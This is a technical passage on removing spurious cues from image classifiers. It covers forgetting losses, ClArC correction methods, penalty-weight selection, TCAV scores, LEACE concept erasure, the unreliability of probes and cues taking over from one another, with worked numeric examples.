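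$$w = \frac{\theta^{\top}\Pi\beta}{1+\beta^{\top}\Pi\beta}$$

and removing the cue changes the expected squared error by

$$2w\,\beta^{\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\theta \;-\; w^2\,\beta^{\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\beta$$

A positive value means removal hurts. For the value to be positive, the cue and the label must be related in the same way in directions the training data missed as in those it covered. In the small example, if $z_2$ has an average square of 1, the formula gives $4\alpha - \alpha^2$, which is positive for $\alpha$ between 0 and 4.

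Removing a cue can affect groups differently. Suppose the label is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, the cue is $z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the training example again has only $z_1 = 1$. The model with the cue predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. Removing the cue hurts predictions for inputs that differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps those that differ mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang's description of this example swaps the two groups. They also prove that balancing the data, so that the cue is independent of the label, does not guarantee that removal will help.

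These results apply when the cue stays tied to the same features at test time. Khani and Liang prove that if someone can change the cue separately, for example by pasting a blue square onto an albatross, the model that uses the cue always has a higher worst-case error over such changes than the model with the cue removed.

#### Earrings and lipstick

Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The cue was whether the person wore earrings. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over 50 runs.

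| Group | Share of photographs | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Accuracy fell by one point overall, but it rose by 26 points for people with earrings only and fell by 11 for people with both. Removing a cue also lowered average accuracy on pairs of digits, from 92.7% to 92.1%, and on toxic comments, from 90.1% to 89.0%.

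This is only indirect evidence about forgetting losses, because the network received the cue as a separate input, and removing that input left the earrings visible in the photograph. It is also unclear why accuracy fell. A network trained on 1,000 photographs recognises lipstick imperfectly, so earrings may have helped as extra evidence, as in the 80% and 95% example. The gap on the digits shrank with more training data, which fits either explanation.

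Their remedy is *self-training*. The network with the cue labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a new network without the cue learns from both those labels and the original ones. On the lipstick task, the new network scored 83.2% overall and 58.7% on people with earrings only, so it kept most of the benefit of removal with little loss of overall accuracy.

Self-training would be risky for the auklets. If the unlabelled photographs included auklets without squares, the first network would mislabel many of them, and the new network would learn those mistakes.

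### Useful features that overlap with the cue

A correction can also damage features that the user did not mean to forbid. This happens when a cue and a useful feature change some of the same internal activations, an overlap known as *entanglement*.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The cue adds $(1, 0)$ to their activations, a useful feature adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the head has weights $(2, 1)$. The cue and the feature each add 2 to the score. Projecting out the cue's direction removes the first neuron's contribution, so the cue no longer affects the score and the feature adds only 0.8. Further training can restore the feature's effect by raising the second weight from 1 to 2.5, but this also makes the score 2.5 times as sensitive to anything else that changes the second neuron.

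This may help explain why projection without later training can lower clean accuracy much more than a penalty during fine-tuning. Across the twelve networks that Dreyer and colleagues corrected, the largest drop was 5.5 points with the penalty method, RR-ClArC, and 64.5 points with the projection method, P-ClArC.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) looked for entanglement directly. They computed a concept direction for bright reflections in skin-lesion photographs and measured how strongly photographs without reflections activated it. The values varied, although they should have been about the same if the direction represented only reflections. They were especially high for pale skin and white patches. White patches may help with the diagnosis, so a network that stops responding to this direction could lose useful evidence.

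### Correcting only some classes or images

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether forgetting the timestamp on tench photographs harms other classes for which a timestamp is legitimate evidence. They added timestamps to photographs of all classes and selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included "web site", "scoreboard" and "digital clock". They then measured how each correction changed accuracy on clean photographs of those 20 classes.

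A-ClArC and P-ClArC, which can't target a single class, lowered VGG-16's accuracy on this group. RR-ClArC and the pixel-based penalty preserved it when they applied only to the "tench" score. When RR-ClArC applied to every class, the results were similar to those of A-ClArC and P-ClArC. Comparing the two versions of RR-ClArC is the most informative, because they differ only in which classes the penalty covers. The results are averages over the 20 classes, so they don't show how much accuracy fell on "digital clock" itself.

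Overall accuracy would barely reflect this harm. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even a 10-point drop in each of the 20 selected classes would lower the average by only 0.2 points.

P-ClArC instead raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the selected classes. It gives every image the same value along the timestamp direction, which increases the value for images that started below it. This can make the network more likely to recognize a scoreboard, but the gain doesn't come from forgetting.

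A class-specific penalty may also leave some reliance on the cue. Suppose a photograph of a tench has a score of 5 for "tench" and 2 for "digital clock". If a timestamp no longer affects the "tench" score but still raises the "digital clock" score by 4, to 6, the prediction changes to "digital clock". Testing only whether timestamps raise the "tench" score would miss this.

R-ClArC, a method by Bareeva and colleagues, corrects only some predictions when the network is in use. It first makes an ordinary prediction, then applies the P-ClArC projection only if the predicted class is one that the user has linked to the cue, if a detector finds the cue in the image, or if both conditions hold. The table shows percentage accuracy on skin lesions, first on photographs without cues and then on photographs with an added reflection.

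| Projection applied | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| For linked classes | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| For linked classes, if the detector finds the cue | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Correcting only linked classes avoided most of the damage to clean accuracy, and it also gave the best results on photographs with reflections for two of the three architectures. Requiring both conditions protected EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy better but left VGG-16 with only 27.4% accuracy on photographs with reflections. This stricter rule limits the correction because the original prediction stays in place when the detector misses the cue.

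R-ClArC doesn't change what the network has learned. A forgetting loss could not use the same rule directly, because it changes the weights used for every later image. The closest equivalent for a forgetting loss is a penalty on selected classes.

### Protecting useful features

The remembering loss also helps protect accuracy by rewarding part-prototypes for responding to patches that the user has approved. Its benefit depends on its weight relative to the forgetting loss.

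In the earlier example, the part-prototype for a blue wing lies at a squared distance of 1 from the forbidden square. If the user has approved the wing, the best position for the part-prototype depends on the two weights. The calculation uses the exponential activation with $\gamma = 1$ and leaves out the ordinary loss.

| Forgetting weight | Remembering weight | Activation on the wing | Activation on the square |
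|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

When the forgetting and remembering losses have equal weights, the part-prototype keeps most of its response to the wing but also some of its response to the square. With a forgetting weight of 100, which Bontempelli and colleagues used in their bird experiments, a remembering weight of 1 barely protects the response to the wing. They didn't test the remembering loss separately, so it's unclear how well it works in practice.

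When a method represents concepts as directions, a user can try to separate the cue's direction from the useful feature's before penalising anything. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a loss that makes the directions for different concepts perpendicular. Its example is "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of men and therefore get similar directions. Removing a cue affected correlated concepts less with the adjusted directions than with ordinary directions.

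Whether this solves the problem depends on why the directions were similar. If the necktie's direction included some of the beard's only because the example photographs contained both, separating the two should bring the direction closer to the necktie's true effect. But if the network uses some of the same neurons for both, a perpendicular direction can't capture the whole cue. In the two-neuron example, the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to the useful feature. Projecting it out preserves the feature's full effect of 2 on the score, but the cue still adds 1.2.

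More accurate examples also improve the estimated direction. Bareeva and colleagues computed directions from pairs of images with and without an added cue. Compared with using ordinary examples, this raised the average cosine between the direction and the measured effect from 0.56 to 0.82 for a green box in synthetic bird images and from 0.47 to 0.62 for the reflections. However, pale skin and white patches activated the improved direction, so the better estimate reduced the error in the direction but did not remove the overlap.

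### When the penalty is too strong

Dreyer and colleagues varied RR-ClArC's penalty weight for VGG-16 and measured accuracy on images with the cue. Accuracy rose with the weight up to a turning point and then fell. Attribution to the cue was lowest near the turning point. At higher weights, the attribution maps for hand X-rays and skin lesions no longer highlighted sensible parts of the image.

A small model helps to explain the curve. Suppose a network gives the cue a weight $c$, the ordinary loss is $\frac{1}{2}(c-4)^2$, and the penalty is $\lambda c^2$. The total is lowest at

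$$c = \frac{4}{1+2\lambda}$$

This gives a weight of 2 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.36 at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.04 at $\lambda = 50$. At $\lambda = 50$, 99% of the reliance is gone, so a stronger penalty can achieve little more.

In this model the penalty affects only the cue, so the best solution never gets worse at forgetting, and the fall in accuracy must have another cause. Dreyer and colleagues point to inaccurate directions and entanglement, either of which makes a strong penalty suppress useful features too.

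Training can also become unstable. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.0001 for most of their corrections. At that rate, plain gradient descent on the small model overshoots by more with each step once $\lambda$ exceeds about 10,000. The threshold would be different in a real network because the penalty has a different scale there, but instability would fit their finding that accuracy at very high penalty weights kept falling as training continued. Low weights needed more passes through the data to take effect, so comparing weights after a single pass could make a low one look worse than it is.

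The best weight varied by orders of magnitude between networks and cues. For the brightness cue, it was $10^8$ with VGG-16, $5 \times 10^9$ with ResNet-18 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ with EfficientNet-B0. For the pixel-based penalty with VGG-16, it was 0.05 for brightness, 50 for the hidden message and 500,000 for the collar. The weight of 1,000 that suited most of Ross and colleagues' experiments doesn't carry over to other networks and cues.

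### Accuracy losses in recent unlearning experiments

In the unlearning results that Aylapuram and colleagues reported in 2025, test accuracy fell by 0.8 to 43.3 points across all the methods and datasets they tested, and by more than 5 points in 11 of 14 cases. They nevertheless describe these results as having "minimal accuracy loss".

The smallest drop in test accuracy, from 85.5% to 84.7%, came from SCRUB on the small images with red patches. SCRUB trains a network to imitate a second network on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. On the bird species, it lowered test accuracy from 78.7% to 45.7%. Its accuracy on the birds' retain set fell only from 81.3% to 79.2%, so checking the retained examples alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

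A small loss in accuracy can also come with mistakes that are less evenly distributed between groups. On the face images, SCRUB lowered accuracy at detecting smiles by 3.2 points and reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of "smiling" predictions by 58%. But the gap in their error rates grew by 71%.

For the birds, the drop doesn't measure the price of forgetting distance alone, because the forget set also contained legitimate examples of the species.

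### Choosing the penalty weight

In the example with the 95% cue, a classifier that follows the cue would score 95% on validation images from the same source, while one that doesn't use it would score 80%. Selecting the penalty weight by this accuracy would therefore give zero, or a weight too small to have much effect.

Dreyer and colleagues chose their weights on validation images, but they don't specify how many of those images contained the cue. A person correcting a real network may have no validation data in which the cue is misleading, but they can make some if the cue is easy to add. For example, pasting blue squares onto albatross photographs tests whether the network still treats the square as evidence for auklets, even if no photograph of an auklet without a square exists.

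One workable procedure measures the benefit and the damage separately.

1. Fine-tune copies of the network with penalty weights a factor of ten apart, including zero, for the same number of passes through the data.
2. Add the cue to validation images that lack it, and measure how much each network's output changes.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on the unaltered images, class by class, and rule out weights that cause an unacceptable loss.
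4. Among the remaining weights, take the smallest one beyond which the effect of the cue hardly falls any further, then try values close to it.

The copy with a weight of zero matters because further training can change accuracy even without a penalty. Checking each class separately can reveal damage to the classes that resemble timestamps. Dreyer and colleagues' results support searching a wide range of weights, though they don't test this whole procedure.

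Some cues, such as a collar or a patient's posture, are hard to add realistically, but the user can instead cover the cue in existing images. Aylapuram and colleagues suspected that training on covered patches had taught their network to use the absence of a patch. The network can't learn this from covered images that are used only for validation. The cover itself may still affect the output, so the user should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere in each image and compare the two changes in output.

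A user who can neither add nor cover the cue can use Ross and colleagues' rule of making the penalty and the cross-entropy about equal in size. The rule doesn't measure reliance, so it is better for finding a starting value than for deciding when to stop.

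## How to tell whether a concept is gone, unused or replaced

After a correction, a concept is *unused* if the output no longer depends on it, *gone* if the activations no longer contain information about it, and *replaced* if the network now relies more on another cue. Higher accuracy on images with a misleading cue does not by itself show which of these happened. Each outcome needs its own test, because a concept can be unused but still present in the activations, and it can be replaced whether or not it is gone.

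### Adding and removing the cue

To test whether a concept is unused, the user can add the cue to images that lack it and measure how much the output changes. Let $s(x)$ be the log odds that the network gives to a class, and let $x_n^+$ be image $x_n$ with the cue added. The average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|s(x_n^+)-s(x_n)\right|$$

The absolute value keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out.

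Counting changed predictions is a less sensitive test than measuring changes in the scores. Suppose a network uses eight cues, each of which adds 1 to the correct class's lead when it agrees with the label and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. If all eight agree, reversing one lowers the lead from 8 to 6, so the prediction stays the same even though the network relies on that cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found this problem in networks that learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues. Counting changed predictions detected no cues in three of five runs, while measuring score changes detected all eight.

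An edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the cue. For example, pasting a blue square onto a photograph may hide part of the bird. The edit's effect should therefore be compared with that of another edit of the same kind. Alavi first used mild pixel changes as the baseline, and the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. These false alarms disappeared when the baseline was changed to harmless edits of the same kind, but Alavi introduced that baseline only after seeing the first results.

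### The TCAV score

Some concepts, such as a patient's posture, are hard to add to an image. The TCAV score uses a concept direction $h$ instead of edited images. It is the share of images with the cue for which a small step along $h$ raises the output:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_{\mathrm{bias}} : \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h > 0\}\right|}{|X_{\mathrm{bias}}|}$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{bias}}$ is the set of images with the cue, and $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. Dreyer and colleagues treat 0.5 as the target, because a concept with only a random effect should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the output, and a score near 0 usually means the concept lowers it.

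The score ignores the size of the effect, as these invented rates of change for four images show.

| Rates of change along $h$ | TCAV score | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 5, 5, −5, −5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network with rates of 5 and −5 meets the target despite being very sensitive to the concept. A completely insensitive network scores 0 because the formula counts only rates above zero.

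When RR-ClArC corrected ResNet-18 on the skin lesions, accuracy on images with the hidden message rose from 56.8% to 71.2%, and the gap between that and accuracy on clean images shrank from 25.0 to 7.3 points. This suggests that the network still relied on the message, but much less than before. The TCAV score fell only from 1.00 to 0.76, which on its own could suggest that the correction mostly failed.

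Scores far from 0.5 are especially likely when the rest of the network is close to linear. A linear head has the same rate of change for every image, so its score is 0 or 1 however small that rate is. The uncorrected ResNet-18, whose head is nearly linear, scored 1.00 for all three planted cues.

On the ImageNet timestamp, the pixel-based penalty moved ResNet-18's score from 1.00 to 0.08. The new score is almost as far from the target as the old one, but biased accuracy rose from 52.9% to 59.1%. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores the size of the sensitivity, which they report separately. Both measures depend on the accuracy of $h$, and both can miss the effect of a whole cue where the gradient is flat.

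### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers often test whether a concept is gone by training a second classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the concept from the network's activations. If a linear probe does no better on new images than always guessing the same answer, this suggests that the activations contain little linear information about the concept.

*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when linear probes must fail in this sense. Let $z$ be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if

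$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid z=1] = \mathbb{E}[a \mid z=0]$$

If the groups have the same mean, a linear probe can't beat a constant prediction under a convex loss. The probe's average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's mean, so it is the same for every group. Because the loss is convex, predicting that average for every example gives an average loss no higher than the probe's.

The LEACE method makes the smallest average change to the activations that gives both groups the same mean. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

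$$r(a) = a - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(a-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse.

In the earlier example with two neurons, a square adds $(1,0)$ and the sky adds a random multiple of $(0.8,0.6)$. Then $\delta$ is $(1,0)$, while $\Sigma^{+}\delta$ points along $(0.6,-0.8)$, the direction the linear classifier found. LEACE uses the classifier's direction to measure how much of the square is present, then subtracts that amount along the square's direction. This leaves the sky's effect intact, whereas projecting out $(1,0)$ would remove part of it.

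Even with this guarantee, some linear classifiers may still detect the concept. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 0 in images without a square. In images with a square, it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, so both groups have a mean of 0. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing, but classifying images with an activation above 0.5 as having a square is right 87.5% of the time if half the images have squares. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise points out that equal means don't stop a linear score from ranking examples with the concept above those without it. In the example, a nonlinear probe that checks whether the activation differs from zero would make no mistakes.

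The means can also match overall but differ within each class. If a square raises an activation by 1 in auklet photographs and lowers it by 1 in equally many albatross photographs, the changes cancel, but a probe trained only on auklet photographs would still detect the square.

This may help explain a result in *LEACE* for the language model BERT. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used the erased representations to predict professions. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions within a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations. The erasure had equalised the mean representations for men and women over all biographies, but not within each profession.

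### Erasing a concept to test its use

Erasure can also help test whether a network uses a concept that is hard to edit in the input. *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses parts of speech. The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because an older erasure method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, probably by damaging other features too.

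In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information had the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes detect this information best in earlier layers. A probe's accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's output depends on the concept there.

### Why probes mislead

A probe for blue squares can succeed by detecting auklets when only auklets have squares. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even when the probe gains no accuracy from the correlated feature.

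Suppose four images have concept and task feature values of $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$, respectively. The sign of the concept feature identifies the concept in every image. A probe that uses only the concept feature leaves a distance of 1 between its boundary and the nearest image. Weighting both features equally increases this distance to 1.41. A probe trained to maximise the distance therefore also uses the task feature, and unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution with enough training.

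Projecting out this probe's direction changes an image's values from $(p,m)$ to

$$\left(\frac{p-m}{2},\;\frac{m-p}{2}\right)$$

A task classifier that used only $m$ now receives $(m-p)/2$, so the attempted removal has made it rely on the concept. Kumar and colleagues observed the same failure in text classifiers. Repeatedly projecting out probe directions caused a classifier that did not use the concept either to start using it or to become less accurate. A drop in accuracy after this kind of removal is therefore weak evidence that the original network relied on the concept.

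LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it erases the difference between the mean representations of images with and without squares. If only auklet images have squares, it erases information about the bird along with the square.

A better test set has squares on half of the photographs of every species, with a separate probe for each species. It also helps to run the same probe on a network that never saw squares during its bird training. Pretrained image layers may well represent blue squares already, so an accurate probe is not evidence that the representation came from the faulty training.

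### Lost and hidden concepts

*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside a ResNet-18 that learns one set of image classes after another. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training on five new classes lowered accuracy on the first five from 93.3% to 66.9%.

The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They treated these features as stand-ins for concepts and checked which ones seemed to disappear after the network was trained on new classes. They then tested each missing feature in two ways.

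1. They fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and counted a feature as recovered if it became active again.
2. For features that did not return, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the new activations where the feature had originally been active.

The linear map recovered many of the missing features, and no feature met the researchers' criterion for being lost. That criterion was very strict. It required an F1 score of exactly zero, meaning the classifier never correctly detected the feature. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a barely detectable feature may be lost for practical purposes. In a longer experiment with ten sets of classes, features became harder to detect as ordinary training continued, but this hardly happened with a method that trains the network to preserve its earlier answers.

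This forgetting was accidental, and no loss term targeted a particular concept, so the study does not directly test forgetting losses. But it does show that a network can retain much of the information even after a large drop in accuracy. Leftover information is expected with RR-ClArC because the method freezes layers that already respond to the cue.

### Whether forgetting has to remove the information

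A bird classifier can work well even if it keeps some information about blue squares, and removing a concept completely can harm other classes or features that overlap with it. Kumar and colleagues also consider incomplete removal acceptable in practice, and prioritize preserving the features the task needs.

Removing a concept could give broader assurance than testing the network's response to it. Adding squares to test photographs shows only how the network responds to those squares in those photographs. If the activations contained no information about squares, later layers could not respond to any square. A linear probe's failure to detect the concept doesn't provide this assurance, because later layers may compute nonlinear functions of the activations. LEACE's guarantee is also about averages, so even a linear head may respond differently to images with and without the concept.

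Removing a concept from a network's activations matters more when other people will train new classifiers on them, or when they could reveal something private. In those cases, a forgetting loss that only stops one classifier from using the concept is not enough, and the gender result suggests that linear erasure may not be enough either. If a classifier's weights will stay fixed, it makes more sense to aim for non-reliance, which edited images test more directly than probes do.

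### When another cue takes over

After users rejected branches and sky as cues for some bird species, the next round of ProtoPDebug showed that the network was using the sea for another. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that earlier corrections may cause such cues to emerge. This is plausible because a network that can no longer use one cue gets a stronger training signal to find other features, which may include the beak and the water. But their experiment had no control network trained for equally long without feedback, so the network might have started using the sea anyway.

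*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced UrbanCars, a benchmark for studying networks when images contain more than one cue. Networks classify a car's body type, with the background and a second object in the image as cues. The paper used 4,000 training images for each of the two classes, and 500 images each for validation and testing. The benchmark measures how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is unusual, and when both are.

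The researchers found that existing methods, including those designed to correct shortcuts, struggled with several cues at once, and that reducing reliance on one could increase reliance on another. Alavi later reported an example on UrbanCars, where Just Train Twice, a method that trains again with more weight on images the first network misclassified, closed the background gap but widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%, so the correction was useful overall.

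The gap can widen even if reliance on the other cue hasn't increased. Suppose the car adds 1.5 to the correct class's lead, while the background and the object each add 2 if they are usual for that class and subtract 2 if they are not. The table shows the lead before and after a correction that removes only the object's effect.

| Background | Object | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
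| Usual | Usual | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Unusual | Usual | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Usual | Unusual | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Unusual | Unusual | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The network now misclassifies cars with an unusual background and a usual object, which it used to classify correctly. It still relies on the background as much as before, but the object no longer compensates for an unusual one. Alavi proves that in a simple linear model of this kind, accuracy can fall for some groups but never for the worst group.

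The same pattern appeared in Alavi's experiment with bird photographs, where the background and a watermark were both cues. Training on images with varied backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermarks instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with varied backgrounds, 85.8% with varied watermarks, and 98.2% with both. These corrections used edited training images, so the effect sizes may differ for a forgetting loss. Alavi also used AI tools to develop the proofs and experiments, which makes independent replication especially valuable.

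To tell whether one cue has replaced another, the user can measure $\Delta$ for each suspected cue before and after the correction. If $\Delta$ for the background rises, the network relies on the background more. If it stays the same while accuracy on unusual backgrounds falls, the correction has exposed reliance that was already there. Doubling all of a network's scores also doubles $\Delta$, so the user should compare $\Delta$ with the correct class's typical lead. Comparing the corrected network with a copy fine-tuned without the penalty helps separate the effect of the correction from that of further training.

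This test works only for cues that somebody suspects. Inspecting the part-prototypes again, as ProtoPDebug does after every round, can reveal others.

### Whether the forgetting loss prevents relapse

Bontempelli and colleagues claim that the forgetting loss prevents a network from learning the same cue again. The loss does penalise part-prototypes that return to a stored patch, but their experiments don't separately test whether it prevents relearning. In the coloured-square experiment, the loss was active from the start, so the network had no learned cue to return to. In the experiment with real users, the network avoided the rejected cues in most cases, but they didn't compare this with further training without the loss.

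A direct test would start with two copies of a network that has learned the squares and then forgotten them. Both would train further on the same photographs with squares, one with the forgetting loss still active and one without it. A third network, which had never seen squares, would also train without the loss. After each pass through the data, the researchers would add squares to new photographs and measure $\Delta$.

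If only the copy with the forgetting loss kept ignoring the squares, that would support the claim. If both copies ignored them, the original correction would have been enough, at least for that amount of training. If the corrected copy without the loss learned to use squares faster than the network that had never seen them, it had probably kept something useful for detecting them. More generally, content that a network seems to have forgotten can return after further training.

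The test should also include squares of other sizes and shades, because the forbidden set penalises only responses to similar patches. *LEACE* raises the related question of whether a network trained with erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.
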